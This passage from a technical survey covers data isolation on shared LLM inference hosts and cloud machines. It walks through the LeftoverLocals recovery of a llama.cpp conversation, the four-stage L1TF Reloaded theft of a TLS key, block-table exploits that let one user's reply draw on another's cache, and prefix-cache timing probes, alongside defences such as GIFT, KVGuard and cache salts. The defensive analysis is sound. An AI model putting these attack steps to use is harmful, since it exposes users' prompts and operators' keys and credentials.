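| CuSafe | Each array | No | Yes, according to its authors |
| GPUShield | Each array | Yes | No |
| GPUArmor | Each array | Yes | No |
| CHERI-SIMT | Each pointer | Yes | No |

Time-sharing and MIG are the safer choices for a live service whose tenants don't trust each other, because NVIDIA supports both and neither depends on rewriting the tenants' kernels. CuSafe and cuCatch are more useful to a tenant who wants to find missing checks before a customer does.

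### Do GPUs leak through speculation?

Guardian's masks are meant to stop real out-of-bounds accesses. Neither Pavlidakis and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested whether a GPU also reads out of bounds speculatively.

GPUs need speculative execution less than CPUs do. When one group of threads is waiting for memory, a GPU usually switches to another group that is ready to run, so it stays busy without executing past an unresolved branch. This makes Spectre v1 less likely in a GPU kernel but doesn't rule it out, and public documentation does little to settle the question. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) says that CPU instruction sets come with volumes of documentation, while NVIDIA provides a few short tables.

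If a GPU did speculate past branches, Guardian's explicit checks might fail, but its AND and OR operations should still work, for the same reason that masks work on a CPU.

The known CPU attacks are a more immediate concern for Guardian's manager, which runs on the CPU. It looks up each tenant's partition and kernels using values from that tenant's process, and it keeps this information for all tenants in one address space. Any lookup that uses such a value as an array index is a candidate for the CPU masks described earlier.

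### Data that an earlier kernel left behind

A tenant can also read another tenant's data without using an invalid address. On GPUs affected by LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability discovered by Tyler Sorensen of the security firm Trail of Bits, a kernel can read what an earlier one left in the small, fast memory inside each compute unit. OpenCL, a programming framework that works with many makers' GPUs, calls this local memory, while NVIDIA calls it shared memory. Guardian treats it as safe because kernels running at the same time can't read each other's, but LeftoverLocals involves kernels that run one after another.

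The attacker runs a program on the same machine and repeatedly launches a kernel that copies the contents of local memory before writing anything to it. This takes fewer than ten lines of code and no special privileges. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each launch recovered about 5.5 megabytes. Trail of Bits used it to read a victim's conversation with a seven-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp:

1. The attacker collects fragments of the weights while the victim uses the model. They get about 80 megabytes per pass through the model, enough to recognise a public model and download a copy.
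2. The attacker waits for the model's last layer, whose input is only about 4 kilobytes and fits entirely in local memory.
3. The attacker copies that input and multiplies it by the downloaded weights, which gives the token the victim is about to see.

The recovered text had a few repeated, missing or wrong words but was easy to follow. To keep the demonstration simple, Trail of Bits had replaced llama.cpp's matrix-vector multiplication routine with a more conventional one. They believe the attack would also work on the original routine but would need more complicated mathematics.

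Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google later found it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed their devices weren't affected, and a test on Intel hardware found no leak. By January 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked. Qualcomm had patched some devices, Imagination had released a fix, and AMD was still working on one. Operators with GPUs from any of these four makers should check the maker's current security bulletin. Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were probably not exposed, because they rarely let customers share a GPU in this way, but it had no conclusive evidence.

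Masking has no effect on this attack, because every index the attacker's kernel uses is valid. The GPU or its driver has to clear local memory after each kernel, before any other kernel can run. An open-source driver for AMD GPUs did clear it, but with a separate kernel, so an attacker's kernel could run first. A program can also overwrite its own data with zeros at the end of each kernel, but the programmer then has to stop the compiler from removing those writes as unnecessary, since the kernel never reads the zeros.

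When a tenant leaves, Guardian's manager can give that tenant's partition to someone else. The masks will let the new tenant read everything left in the partition, so the manager also has to overwrite it before the new tenant's first kernel starts. At the RTX A4000's maximum memory speed of 448 gigabytes per second, clearing 8 GiB would take about 19 milliseconds.

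## Does moving secrets out of reachable memory protect tenants on a shared host?

In 2025, researchers ran the same speculative attack on Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose hypervisors contained the same unmasked index. They read the private key of a web server in another virtual machine on Google Cloud. On AWS, they could tell that other virtual machines were running but could not read their memory, because AWS had removed that memory from the addresses its hypervisor could reach.

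### Why one index can reach the whole host

A kernel has to access every page of memory (usually 4,096 bytes) at some point, for instance to clear it before a program gets it or to fill it from disk. Creating a mapping each time and removing it afterwards would be slow, so Linux maps all physical memory once, in a long block called the direct map. To find any byte, the kernel adds the byte's physical address to the block's starting address.

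KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, runs in the same address space as the rest of the kernel. Guests (virtual machines on the host) use ordinary host memory, so the direct map includes their memory too.

Suppose KVM has an array of eight-byte entries 50 GiB into the direct map, and another tenant's key is 300 GiB into it. The distance is 250 GiB, so this index reaches the key:

250 × 2^30 / 8 = 33,554,432,000

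A bounds check rejects an out-of-range index, but a processor that speculates past the check reads the secret anyway. Tenants can't prevent this by masking the indices in their own programs, because the vulnerable lookup is in the hypervisor.

### Half a gadget in KVM

In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues describe finding such a lookup after a few hours of reading KVM's code. A guest can use a hypercall, a request to the hypervisor, to ask KVM to run a particular virtual CPU next. KVM checks the CPU's number against the highest valid one, then uses it to index an array of pointers. The guest can supply any number, and it can train the branch predictor and delay the check as in any Spectre v1 attack.

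This is a half-Spectre gadget, like the plain embedding lookup, because KVM does nothing afterwards that would reveal the value it loaded. Such code is very common, and developers considered it harmless by itself.

L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) is an old flaw in Intel processors. Each entry in a page table has a flag that shows whether the page is present. If it isn't, the access must fail. Intel's *L1 Terminal Fault* explains that an affected processor can still compute a physical address from the entry before the access fails. If the level-one (L1) data cache, which is each core's smallest and fastest cache, holds data for that address, the processor may pass the data to the instructions that follow.

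The processor normally keeps guests apart by translating their addresses a second time, using tables that the hypervisor controls. L1TF bypasses this second translation. A tenant controls the page tables inside their own virtual machine, so they can write any host physical address into an entry and mark the entry as not present. Their program then uses the value leaked from that address to choose a second address to load, and times memory accesses to work out the value, as in the last steps of Spectre v1.

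L1TF can read only data that is already in the L1 cache, but the half-Spectre gadget lets the attacker choose what is loaded there. Hertogh and colleagues named the combination L1TF Reloaded.

### Why flushing and core scheduling didn't stop it

Both cloud providers already had two software defences against L1TF. The first flushes the L1 data cache before a guest resumes, although Linux by default does this only after certain kinds of hypervisor work. The second is core scheduling, which lets two virtual machines share a core only if they trust each other. This matters because most of these cores run two hardware threads at once, and the threads share an L1 cache.

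The attack needs a virtual machine with two virtual CPUs, one on each thread of a core:

1. Thread A makes the hypercall with an out-of-range number. KVM speculatively loads the secret into the L1 cache.
2. Thread B is still running the attacker's program. It uses L1TF to read the secret from the cache.
3. KVM finishes the hypercall and may flush the cache before thread A resumes, but thread B already has the data.

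Core scheduling doesn't help, because both threads belong to the attacker. It even guarantees that the attacker's two virtual CPUs share a core, which the attack requires.

A hypervisor could pause thread B whenever thread A enters the hypervisor, or stop using the hardware's second translation. Providers avoid both because they are slow. Kernel developers had known about the gap for years. *Re: KVM: x86: Extend Spectre-v1 mitigation*, a 2019 mailing-list message, describes the two-thread attack and says core scheduling doesn't fully prevent it. But Linux's documentation called the attack's practicality "debatable", as Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*.

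L1TF affects Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. The affected server chips are Skylake and earlier, including Broadwell, Haswell, Ivy Bridge and Sandy Bridge. Cascade Lake and later server chips have a hardware fix. Hertogh and colleagues estimated from the providers' specifications that 4 of AWS's 10 Intel-based general-purpose machine types and 4 of Google's 20 might use affected chips. The providers don't publish how many such machines they run.

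### A web server's key on Google Cloud

Hertogh and colleagues rented machines of Google's N1 type and set up an attacker's virtual machine and a victim's. The victim ran Nginx, a common web server, with a private TLS key, which proves the server's identity to visitors. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the server. The attack had four main stages:

1. Find KVM's array in physical memory. The attacker keeps loading the array into the cache and tries one page address after another until the two expected pointers appear. This took 10.9 hours on average, but anything from half an hour to three days in a single run.
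2. Find the victim's virtual machine. The attacker works out where the direct map starts, then follows pointers through the kernel's records to the list of running processes. This took 2.6 hours.
3. Find Nginx inside the victim. The attacker reads both sets of page tables, which makes it possible to translate the victim's addresses. This took 0.3 hours.
4. Read the two prime numbers that make up the key. This took 0.4 hours.

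The whole attack took 14.2 hours on average and succeeded in 25 of 28 runs. The other three failed in the first stage. The hosts in these runs were mostly idle, so Hertogh and colleagues repeated the test while other virtual machines generated heavy cache, disk and network traffic. All ten of those runs succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average.

The attack read about one byte per second. About 95% of the bytes were correct on AWS and on ordinary Linux, but only about half were correct on Google's machines. Google confirmed that a defence it hasn't made public caused the errors. The attackers checked for errors as they went. For example, after following a link forward in a list, they read the backward link to see whether it led to where they had come from. They could also check the key by testing whether the number they had read was prime, because a misread number almost never is.

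To avoid exposing other customers, the researchers rented whole machines and attacked only their own virtual machines. Both providers confirmed that their shared machines use the same hardware and software as the rented ones. On a shared machine, an attacker must first get onto the same host as a worthwhile victim, and the 14.2 hours don't include the time this takes. This step is much easier for an attacker who would accept any victim than for one who wants a particular company's key. Neither provider's monitoring detected the attack during several months of development and testing.

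### Why AWS's guests kept their secrets

On AWS, the attack listed the host's processes and identified both victims, but it could not read their memory, which was not in the direct map. AWS also didn't keep the victims' registers in the record where KVM normally saves them.

According to the disclosure report, KVM's record of a victim's virtual machine on AWS was missing from the direct map but still mapped elsewhere in the kernel's address space, where the researchers eventually read it. They did not check whether guest data remained in other places, such as the kernel's working memory or its buffers for network and disk data. Hertogh and colleagues urged Amazon to publish the details, because its security depends on them.

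AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* claims "natural immunity" to L1TF, because the hypervisor's address space is isolated from customers' memory. The test supports this for guest memory but not for the host's own data. Saidi, in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, claims only that guest data is not at risk, and says customers don't need to do anything. AWS also stresses that customers never share a core at the same time, but that wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the hypervisor runs on the attacker's core.

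Host data can still help an attacker exploit a real out-of-bounds write, because it reveals where things are in memory.

### Exclusive page ownership and process-local memory

The researchers quoted in SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud* credit two kinds of defence at AWS.

Exclusive page-frame ownership (XPFO) gives each physical page a single owner, either the kernel or a program. When the kernel gives a page to a program, it removes that page from the direct map and maps it again only when the kernel needs access. A guest's memory belongs to the host program that runs the virtual machine, so the kernel removes it from the direct map too. In the earlier example, index 33,554,432,000 would lead to an unmapped address, so the processor could not load the key.

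The kernel still has to flush the L1 cache when using XPFO, as Stecklina (2018) confirmed in *Re: Redoing eXclusive Page Frame Ownership*. Unmapping memory limits what an attacker can make the hypervisor load, but L1TF can still read whatever a previous guest left in the cache.

XPFO also leaves the kernel's own data mapped, including the registers KVM saves when a guest pauses, which can contain parts of keys or text. Hillenbrand (2019), in *Process-local memory allocations for hiding KVM secrets*, called the kernel's single global address space a liability on processors that leak data. He proposed memory that the kernel maps only while working for a particular process. Tenant B's saved registers would then be unmapped while KVM handles a request from tenant A.

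Hertogh and colleagues say that unmapping slows the system only a little, but they give no measurement. The slowdown should depend on how often pages change owner, because each time the kernel removes a mapping, every core has to discard its stored copy of it. A virtual machine usually keeps its memory until it shuts down, so most of the slowdown should come when it starts. Programs that constantly allocate and free memory would slow down more. Unmapping individual pages also breaks the direct map's 1-GiB mappings into smaller ones, which the processor handles less efficiently.

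### How Linux and Google repaired it

Raymakers, in *[PATCH v3] KVM*, repaired the flaw directly by applying the kernel's standard masking function to the CPU number after the bounds check, and to a similar index in another hypercall. The first version used the wrong size. KVM's limit is the highest valid number, but the masking function takes the number of entries, which is one more. In a guest with CPUs 0 and 1, the first version would have changed a valid request for CPU 1 into a request for CPU 0. Another developer, Sean Christopherson, noticed the mistake.

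Linux, AWS and Google all adopted the repair, but it covers only those two lookups. In 2020, Google had tried to remove every half-Spectre gadget it could find in KVM, but it missed this one. In June 2026, López (2026), in *[PATCH v3 1/2] KVM* proposed a repair for another lookup. KVM had masked the index for one calculation, then passed the original index to a second function, which used it unmasked. López considered this a very weak gadget that could leak at most one bit, and the index comes from the program that manages the virtual machine, not directly from the guest. But it shows how easily experts can miss an unmasked index when they review code.

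Google also enabled address-space isolation, a form of unmapping, on its affected processors. It paid the researchers $151,515, the largest reward its cloud bug-bounty programme had ever given. In CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data*, a Google spokesperson said the company had put mitigations in place when L1TF first appeared and had now applied new fixes.

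### Related designs and where they run

Address-space isolation gives the kernel two sets of mappings. KVM normally runs with a restricted set that leaves out sensitive data. It switches to the full set only when it needs some of that data, and can limit slow defences, such as flushing the cache, to those switches. Deciding which data is sensitive is difficult, and the attack can still reach any secret that developers leave in the restricted set.

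Amazon engineers have proposed a simpler approach for Linux that removes a guest's entire memory from the direct map. It extends guest_memfd, a way of allocating guest memory introduced in Linux 6.8. According to Kalyazin, this would protect the memory against many undiscovered attacks, because the kernel would have no mapping to read through. Roy (2024), in *Removing Guest Memory from the Host Kernel's Direct Map*, adds that the host still needs its usual access to guest memory, for example to deliver network data. He treats virtual CPU state as a separate thing to protect.

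Browsers apply the same idea to websites. A browser can't check every script for dangerous lookups, so site isolation puts each website in its own process. A malicious script can still speculatively read its own process's memory, as in Kocher and colleagues' JavaScript attack, but other sites' passwords and messages aren't mapped there. Site isolation uses more memory because each process needs its own copy of some data. Subdomains of one site may share a process, so a company that lets strangers publish pages on its subdomains gets less protection.

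| Design | What the vulnerable code can no longer reach | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive page ownership and similar unmapping | Memory that belongs to guests and other programs | AWS's Nitro hypervisor uses this kind of unmapping |
| Process-local memory | The kernel's records about other guests | AWS, though it hasn't published which records |
| Address-space isolation | Data that developers classify as sensitive | Google, on processors with L1TF, since 2025 |
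| guest_memfd outside the direct map | All of a guest's memory | Proposed for Linux in 2024 |
| Site isolation | Other websites' data | On by default in desktop Chrome since 2018 |

In 2024, Jackman was still discussing with other developers how to get Google's design into the standard Linux kernel (*Address Space Isolation*). Operators who run KVM on their own servers should therefore assume that guest memory is in the direct map, unless the documentation for their kernel version shows otherwise. On processors vulnerable to L1TF, they can turn off the second hardware thread and flush the cache every time a guest resumes. This slows the machine but leaves attackers only their own data to read.

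Unmapping limits reads through existing mappings. It offers much less protection against an attacker who takes control of the hypervisor and could create new ones. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list a 2026 flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-53359, in which KVM's code for translating guest addresses uses memory it has already freed. Google patched its running hosts and reported no sign of exploitation. Unmapping in the kernel also doesn't cover the separate host program that manages each virtual machine. Ubuntu's *USN 7864 1* describes VMScape, a branch-prediction flaw that affects this program.

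### What this means for an inference host

Hertogh and colleagues did not attack a model server. What follows is inferred from their results and from how serving systems usually store data.

If an operator runs a model server in a virtual machine with its own GPU, on a host shared with other customers, an attack like L1TF Reloaded could reach the virtual machine's CPU memory but probably not the GPU's memory, which isn't part of the host's ordinary memory. The CPU also normally accesses a plug-in GPU's memory without storing the data in the L1 cache, so L1TF couldn't read it from there.

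The next table shows which data would be exposed and how long reading it would take at one byte per second. The KV-cache figure assumes a model with 32 layers, each storing 4,096 bytes per token.

| Data | In CPU memory? | In GPU memory? | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-byte API key or cloud credential | Yes | No | 40 seconds |
| A 256-byte TLS key | Yes, if the server handles its own encryption | No | 4 minutes |
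| A 2,000-character prompt | Yes, as text and token ids | Yes, as token ids and KV cache | 33 minutes |
| KV cache for one token (128 KiB) | Only if the engine moves blocks there | Yes | 36 hours |
| The embedding table (1.05 billion bytes) | While loading, and sometimes afterwards | Yes | 33 years |

These times are optimistic for the attacker. Reading the TLS key on Google Cloud took about 25 minutes, and the attacker first has to find the victim. But the attacker needs to search only once while both virtual machines keep running. After that, the attacker could read new prompts as they arrive, if each one stays in memory long enough.

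Copying a model's weights this way is impractical. Credentials are a better target because they are short, stay in memory for a long time and may give access to much more. If the operator stores the weights encrypted, the decryption key is just as short and also passes through CPU memory.

Whether an inference host is exposed depends on its processor. Servers built for NVIDIA's H100 and later GPUs generally have newer CPUs that L1TF doesn't affect. But Google has long let customers attach GPUs such as NVIDIA's T4 to older N1 machines, the type used in the test. API front ends that need no GPU handle both prompts and credentials, and they may also run on old general-purpose machines.

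A dedicated host has no other tenants. AWS Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts, for example, ensure that only one customer's virtual machines run on a physical machine at a time. A virtual machine that takes up a whole server, as those with eight GPUs usually do, has much the same effect.

An operator's own virtual machines on a dedicated host can still attack each other. Hertogh and colleagues ran all their cloud tests on dedicated hosts. If an operator lets its customers run code in separate virtual machines on such a host, those customers are co-tenants, and the operator again depends on what the cloud provider's hypervisor has unmapped. A dedicated host also doesn't separate users of the same model server, because their prompts are in the memory of a single process.

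## What protects users who share one serving process?

A serving engine stores its users' conversations in one region of GPU memory and separates them only by a list of block numbers. Bounds checks, masks and padding don't detect a valid block number that belongs to another user, so the defence has to record who owns each block.

### How conversations come to share one array

Engines process requests in batches because one read of the model's weights can serve many requests. With continuous batching, a request leaves the batch as soon as it finishes, and a waiting request takes its place. This makes better use of the GPU, but as *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) points out, requests with different lengths, priorities and lifetimes then share one pool of KV-cache blocks.

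Many earlier systems reserved a continuous stretch of memory for each conversation. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), the paper that introduced vLLM, divided each conversation's cache into small blocks that can be anywhere in GPU memory. The engine allocates the memory for all the blocks once, at start-up. A vLLM block normally holds 16 tokens. At 128 KiB per token, as in the previous section's example, a block takes up 2 MiB. If the engine stores each block in one piece, block b starts at this address:

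start of cache + b × 2 MiB

All the requests run in one process and one GPU context, so the hardware can't distinguish one user's blocks from another's.

### A valid block number with the wrong owner

Suppose the cache has four blocks. Alice's conversation is in blocks 0 and 1, and Bob's is in block 2. Block 3 is free but still holds part of Carol's finished conversation. Bob's block table should contain only the number 2.

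| Number in Bob's block table | Bounds check | Number after masking | Whose data the GPU would read at the masked number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Passes | 2 | Bob's |
| 1 | Passes | 1 | Alice's |
| 3 | Passes | 3 | Carol's |
| 4 | Fails | 0 | Alice's |

Masking leaves block number 1 unchanged, and in the last row it turns an invalid block number into the number of a block that belongs to Alice. Padding after block 3 would catch block number 4 but not 1. Guardian's GPU masks would also allow block number 1, because all four blocks are in one tenant's partition.

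Debugging tools also miss reads of the wrong block. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the memory checker in NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer accepts these reads because it treats the entire KV cache as one valid region.

### Wrong blocks without an attacker

Ordinary bugs can put a wrong number in the table. Cheong and colleagues collected 29 past KV-cache bugs from vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving engine, and found eight new ones. Some let a request use a block after the engine had given it to another request. Others let a request read a block the engine had never filled, or overwrite a block that several requests were sharing.

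One vLLM bug came from padding. For speed, the engine fills a batch to a fixed size with dummy rows. These rows kept old cache positions from earlier work, so they wrote into blocks that belonged to live requests. When Cheong and colleagues replayed the bug, they counted 276 accesses to another request's block in each run, and 30 of the 64 answers differed from those of the repaired version. Most of the past bugs they replayed produced no visible symptom.

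Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested the same two engines with automatically generated groups of overlapping requests. They found 15 vulnerabilities, and developers have confirmed 10 of them. Some broke the isolation between conversations, and an attacker could trigger these with well-formed input. An attacker who can alter answers would still need to control which block the engine picks in order to read a chosen person's conversation.

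### How Bob was greeted as Alice

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, showed what an attacker with that control can do. They used a known flaw in an old version of vLLM to run their own code inside the engine, then changed the block-table lookup to return the first request's blocks for every request. The tensor-index flaws described earlier might also let an attacker run code inside the engine.

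Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting that included their name. Both replies began by greeting Alice. The GPU had run its normal kernels on valid addresses but used Alice's stored keys and values to answer Bob.

An attacker who controls the engine could also read prompts directly from CPU memory, which is easier than using the block table. But the demonstration shows that protecting CPU memory isn't enough. An ownership check inside the engine wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker could have removed it.

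### How GIFT separates users

Shi and colleagues propose GIFT, a defence that treats the whole serving engine as untrusted. It relies on a monitor, a program of about 5,600 lines that runs in its own virtual machine and has sole control of the GPUs.

1. At start-up, the monitor registers the GPU kernels that the model needs and will refuse to run any others. It loads the weights and marks them as belonging to the model. It also stores an encryption key for each user.
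2. The user's device converts the prompt to tokens and encrypts each one with that user's key. It adds a random number to each token first, so that repeated words don't produce repeated ciphertext.
3. The engine schedules and batches the encrypted tokens without being able to read them. When it wants to run a kernel, it sends the monitor a request that states who owns each input.
4. The monitor decrypts each input with the stated owner's key. If the engine has lied about the owner, decryption fails.
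5. Before launching the kernel, the monitor applies a precomputed flow rule, which specifies how the owners of the inputs determine the owners of the outputs. If the kernel would mix two users' data, the monitor refuses to launch it.
6. The monitor encrypts each result with its owner's key before returning it to the engine.

In the Alice and Bob case, the rule for the attention kernel would require Bob's request to use only Bob's blocks. The monitor keeps its own copy of the block table and its own record of who owns each block, so it would find Alice's blocks in Bob's row and reject the launch.

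Tracking the owner of every value would be far too slow, so GIFT records ownership by memory segment. Suppose a kernel processes 64 requests, each with a row of 4,096 values. All the values in a row have the same owner, so 64 records replace 262,144. If the kernel adds a fixed list of values to each row, tracking every instruction would take about 1.8 million operations (7 × 64 × 4,096), while GIFT's rule takes 129 (2 × 64 + 1). The monitor runs these rules on the CPU while the GPU is busy with earlier kernels.

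Developers write the rules in advance, which is possible because these kernels have few branches. Shi and colleagues worked out by hand which inputs affect which outputs, then used a program-analysis tool to confirm that no other inputs could affect those outputs. Their library covers 29 families of kernels.

The monitor must also prevent races. If one kernel overwrites Alice's block with Bob's data while another kernel is still reading it, the result will carry Alice's label but contain Bob's data. The monitor therefore tracks which kernels last read and wrote each segment and delays launches that would conflict.

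### What GIFT costs and leaves out

Shi and colleagues tested GIFT on vLLM and on DistServe, a system that can process prompts on one GPU and generate the answers on another. They also built GIFT-CC, which uses confidential computing, a hardware feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory and its traffic with the GPU. GIFT relies on the operating system and the hypervisor being secure, while GIFT-CC is designed to protect users even from the cloud provider's administrators.

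| System | Hardware | Largest loss of throughput on vLLM | Largest loss on DistServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT | Eight NVIDIA A800 GPUs | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| GIFT-CC, compared with no confidential computing | One NVIDIA H100 | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GIFT-CC, compared with the same engine under confidential computing | One NVIDIA H100 | 1.7% | 2.4% |

With speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, GIFT-CC lost up to 10.7%. Most of that loss came from the confidential-computing hardware. The models had 13 to 72 billion parameters, but the H100 tests left out the largest ones. Monitoring used up to 1.24 extra CPU cores and less than 130 megabytes of memory.

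GIFT's threat model excludes side channels, denial of service and incorrect results, so a compromised engine can still delay or refuse requests, or corrupt a user's answer by shuffling that user's own blocks. GIFT's monitor keeps all users' keys in the CPU memory of one virtual machine, so an attack like L1TF Reloaded could leak them on an affected processor.

GIFT also assumes that the engine never needs to read the text. If an engine is set to stop when the answer contains a certain phrase, for instance, the monitor would have to search for that phrase instead. The random numbers in the encryption probably also prevent ordinary prefix caching, because the engine can't detect that two prompts begin the same way. Shi and colleagues don't list prefix caching among the features they enabled, so their throughput figures don't show what an operator would lose by giving it up.

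Some leaks happen without a wrong block number. *Quantamination* (2026) describes one in dynamic quantisation, which rounds numbers to save memory and time. If the engine computes the rounding scale from the whole batch, each user's data slightly affects the others' results. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) shows that a model's designer can deliberately make it copy data between users in a batch. Before deployment, that paper's checker labels each user's input and tracks the labels through the model to confirm that each output depends on only one user. GIFT's rules should detect this mixing too, but the monitor would then have to reject the kernel, so the operator would need a version that computes a separate scale for each user.

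### Ownership tags inside the engine

Cheong and colleagues' tool KVGuard checks ownership without encryption or a separate monitor. It records which requests may read or write each block and which of the block's entries the current owner has filled. If Bob's table contains a 1, KVGuard looks up block 1, finds that Bob's request may not use it and reports an error. Engines never reuse a request's ID, so a finished request can't regain access when the engine reassigns its old block.

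KVGuard checks the CPU's block table, the copy on the GPU and each access to the cache. It detected all 37 bugs and raised no false alarms. It needed the later checks because 23 of the bugs were detectable only once the table had been copied to the GPU or a kernel was using it.

On a 14-billion-parameter model, KVGuard increased the time per output token by an average of 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. Its records used at most 0.11% as much memory as the KV cache. But on a one-billion-parameter model, where each step is very short, generation took up to 3.7 times as long with ordinary prompts and up to 10.8 times as long with long ones. Cheong and colleagues therefore recommend using KVGuard in testing or on a small sample of production machines. Because it runs inside the engine, it can catch bugs but can't protect against an attacker who has taken over the process.

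### Cache salts and leaks through shared prefixes

Prefix caching lets a request reuse blocks from an earlier request that began with the same tokens. This saves a lot of work because many requests start with the same long instructions. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine computes a hash (a short fingerprint) for each full block from its tokens and the previous block's hash. If a new prompt produces a hash already in the cache, the engine uses the stored block.

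When users share a prefix cache, a faster response reveals that someone has sent the same text before. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token for a new prompt of about 2,100 tokens on an NVIDIA A100, and 32.8 milliseconds when the prefix was cached. An API client can easily measure this gap over a network, as it is more than a million times the 100-nanosecond difference that a remote Spectre attacker would have to detect.

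An attacker guesses how another user's prompt continues and checks whether the answer starts sooner. In vLLM, a guess must match a whole 16-token block, which is practically impossible for free text. But many businesses send prompts built from a template, such as a request for one account's transactions. Addagada points out that an attacker who knows the template can test an account number with a single request.

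OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) rates the severity of this leak in vLLM at 2.6 out of 10 and lists versions before 0.9.0 as affected. Even after an upgrade, users are separated only if their requests carry different cache salts, which are optional values that vLLM includes in the first block's hash. Because each block's hash depends on the one before, requests with different salts never share a block. Weights & Biases' *Prefix caching*, which documents a hosted model service, likewise describes caching as automatic and leaves callers to set the salt.

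A salt works only if the attacker can't use the same one. Addagada's design derives the salt on the server from a secret key and the user's verified identity. The API front end should derive it this way and overwrite any salt that a client supplies. If a tenant serves many customers of its own, one salt per tenant still lets those customers probe each other.

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, tested such leaks on SGLang, which can match prefixes token by token. Without a defence, one attack recovered the first token of a hidden name in 92.4% of cases on a 14-billion-parameter model. A separate cache partition for each tenant reduced the rate to 0.5%, and a salt for each request reduced it to zero.

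But the lost sharing increased the median time to the first token by 44–46% on that model under both methods, even at moderate load. On an eight-billion-parameter model, partitioning limited the server to about 14 requests per second, while a server that kept sharing handled about 1.6 times as many. vLLM's documentation says that salting doesn't compromise performance, which can be true only if users with different salts have little text in common.

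Addagada suggests adding the salt only where prompts start to differ. If 2,000 tokens of instructions are the same for everyone and 119 are private, the engine would recompute 8 blocks instead of 133. He estimates that this keeps 93% of the time saved by caching but hasn't measured it. vLLM's salt currently applies from the first block. The shared part must contain nothing confidential.

Mirage keeps the cache shared but hides the difference in response time between cache hits and misses. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive prefix. The first gets a normal response. If another follows soon afterwards, Mirage delays the whole answer until it looks like a cache miss. In Yan and Zhang's tests, this reduced the success rate of three attacks to 0.4% or less and slowed public prompts by no more than 1.5%. But Mirage counts each signed-in user separately,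 so an attacker with many accounts would apparently get one undelayed guess from each.

Salts and delays don't protect the block table. Once the engine has found a block, it stores the block's number in the table as a plain integer. If a bug changes Bob's entry from 2 to 1, the engine will still read Alice's conversation.

### Clearing freed blocks

If the engine overwrote block 3 with zeros after Carol finished, a wrong number in Bob's table would not expose her data. Clearing a 2-MiB block would take about 5 microseconds at the RTX A4000's memory bandwidth of 448 gigabytes per second, plus the time to launch the kernel.

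vLLM leaves a finished request's blocks in the prefix cache until it needs the space. Clearing them as soon as the request finishes would prevent even Carol from reusing them in her next message. Clearing each block just before giving it to someone else would let her reuse it until then, but her data would stay in memory longer.

Clearing blocks as soon as a conversation ends would stop timing leaks from finished conversations but not from active ones. Clearing them only when they are reassigned would not stop timing leaks from either. Neither choice protects Alice, because her blocks are still in use.

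### A process or a GPU for each tenant

If each tenant has a separate engine process, a tenant's block table can refer only to blocks in that tenant's own cache. Separate processes also prevent timing leaks through shared prefixes, because the tenants have no common cache. They can also contain an attacker who takes over one engine, if the operating system keeps the processes apart and each has its own GPU address space.

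The main drawback of giving each tenant a separate process is that each process needs its own copy of the model in memory. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. On an 80-gigabyte GPU, one process would leave 52 gigabytes for conversations, while two would leave 24 gigabytes between them. Tenants in separate processes also can't share a batch, so the GPU has to read the weights separately for each. Giving each tenant a whole GPU prevents them from competing for memory, but leaves the GPU idle whenever its tenant has no requests.

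| Measure | Stops a read of another user's active block? | Stops prefix timing leaks? | Still works if an attacker controls the engine? | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT | Yes | Outside its threat model | Yes | Up to 4.1% less throughput |
| Ownership tags (KVGuard) | Yes, where enabled | No | No | 3.0–7.4% more time per token on a 14-billion-parameter model |
| Cache salts or partitions | No | Yes | No | 44–46% more time to the first token on a 14-billion-parameter model |
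| Delayed answers (Mirage) | No | Mostly | No | Up to 1.5% more time to the first token for public prompts |
| Clearing blocks at reassignment | No, only leftover data | No | No | Not measured |
| A process or GPU for each tenant | Yes, between tenants | Yes, between tenants | Yes, for other tenants | Not measured |

Separate processes suit a few large tenants better than thousands of individual users, who can't each have a copy of the model.

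## Can model weights and their keys be kept out of reachable memory?

A server can keep its decryption keys and storage credentials away from the code that handles requests. It can't do this with the weights, because the GPU reads them for every token it generates. But a speculative leak that can copy a key in seconds can still be too slow to copy the weights, because they are so much larger.

### From the encrypted file to the GPU

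For example, a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. Its operator might encrypt the file with a 32-byte key and keep it in cloud storage. When the server starts, its loader (the code that reads model files) downloads the file with a storage credential and gets the key from a key-management service. It then decrypts the weights in CPU memory and copies them to the GPU. Without special hardware, the following data is in plaintext (unencrypted) at each stage.

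| Stage | What is in plaintext | Who or what can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Only details such as the file's name and size | Anyone with the storage credential can copy the encrypted file |
| Download | The credential and the key, in CPU memory | The loader's process, the operating system and usually the hypervisor |
| Decryption | The key and the weights, in CPU memory | The same code |
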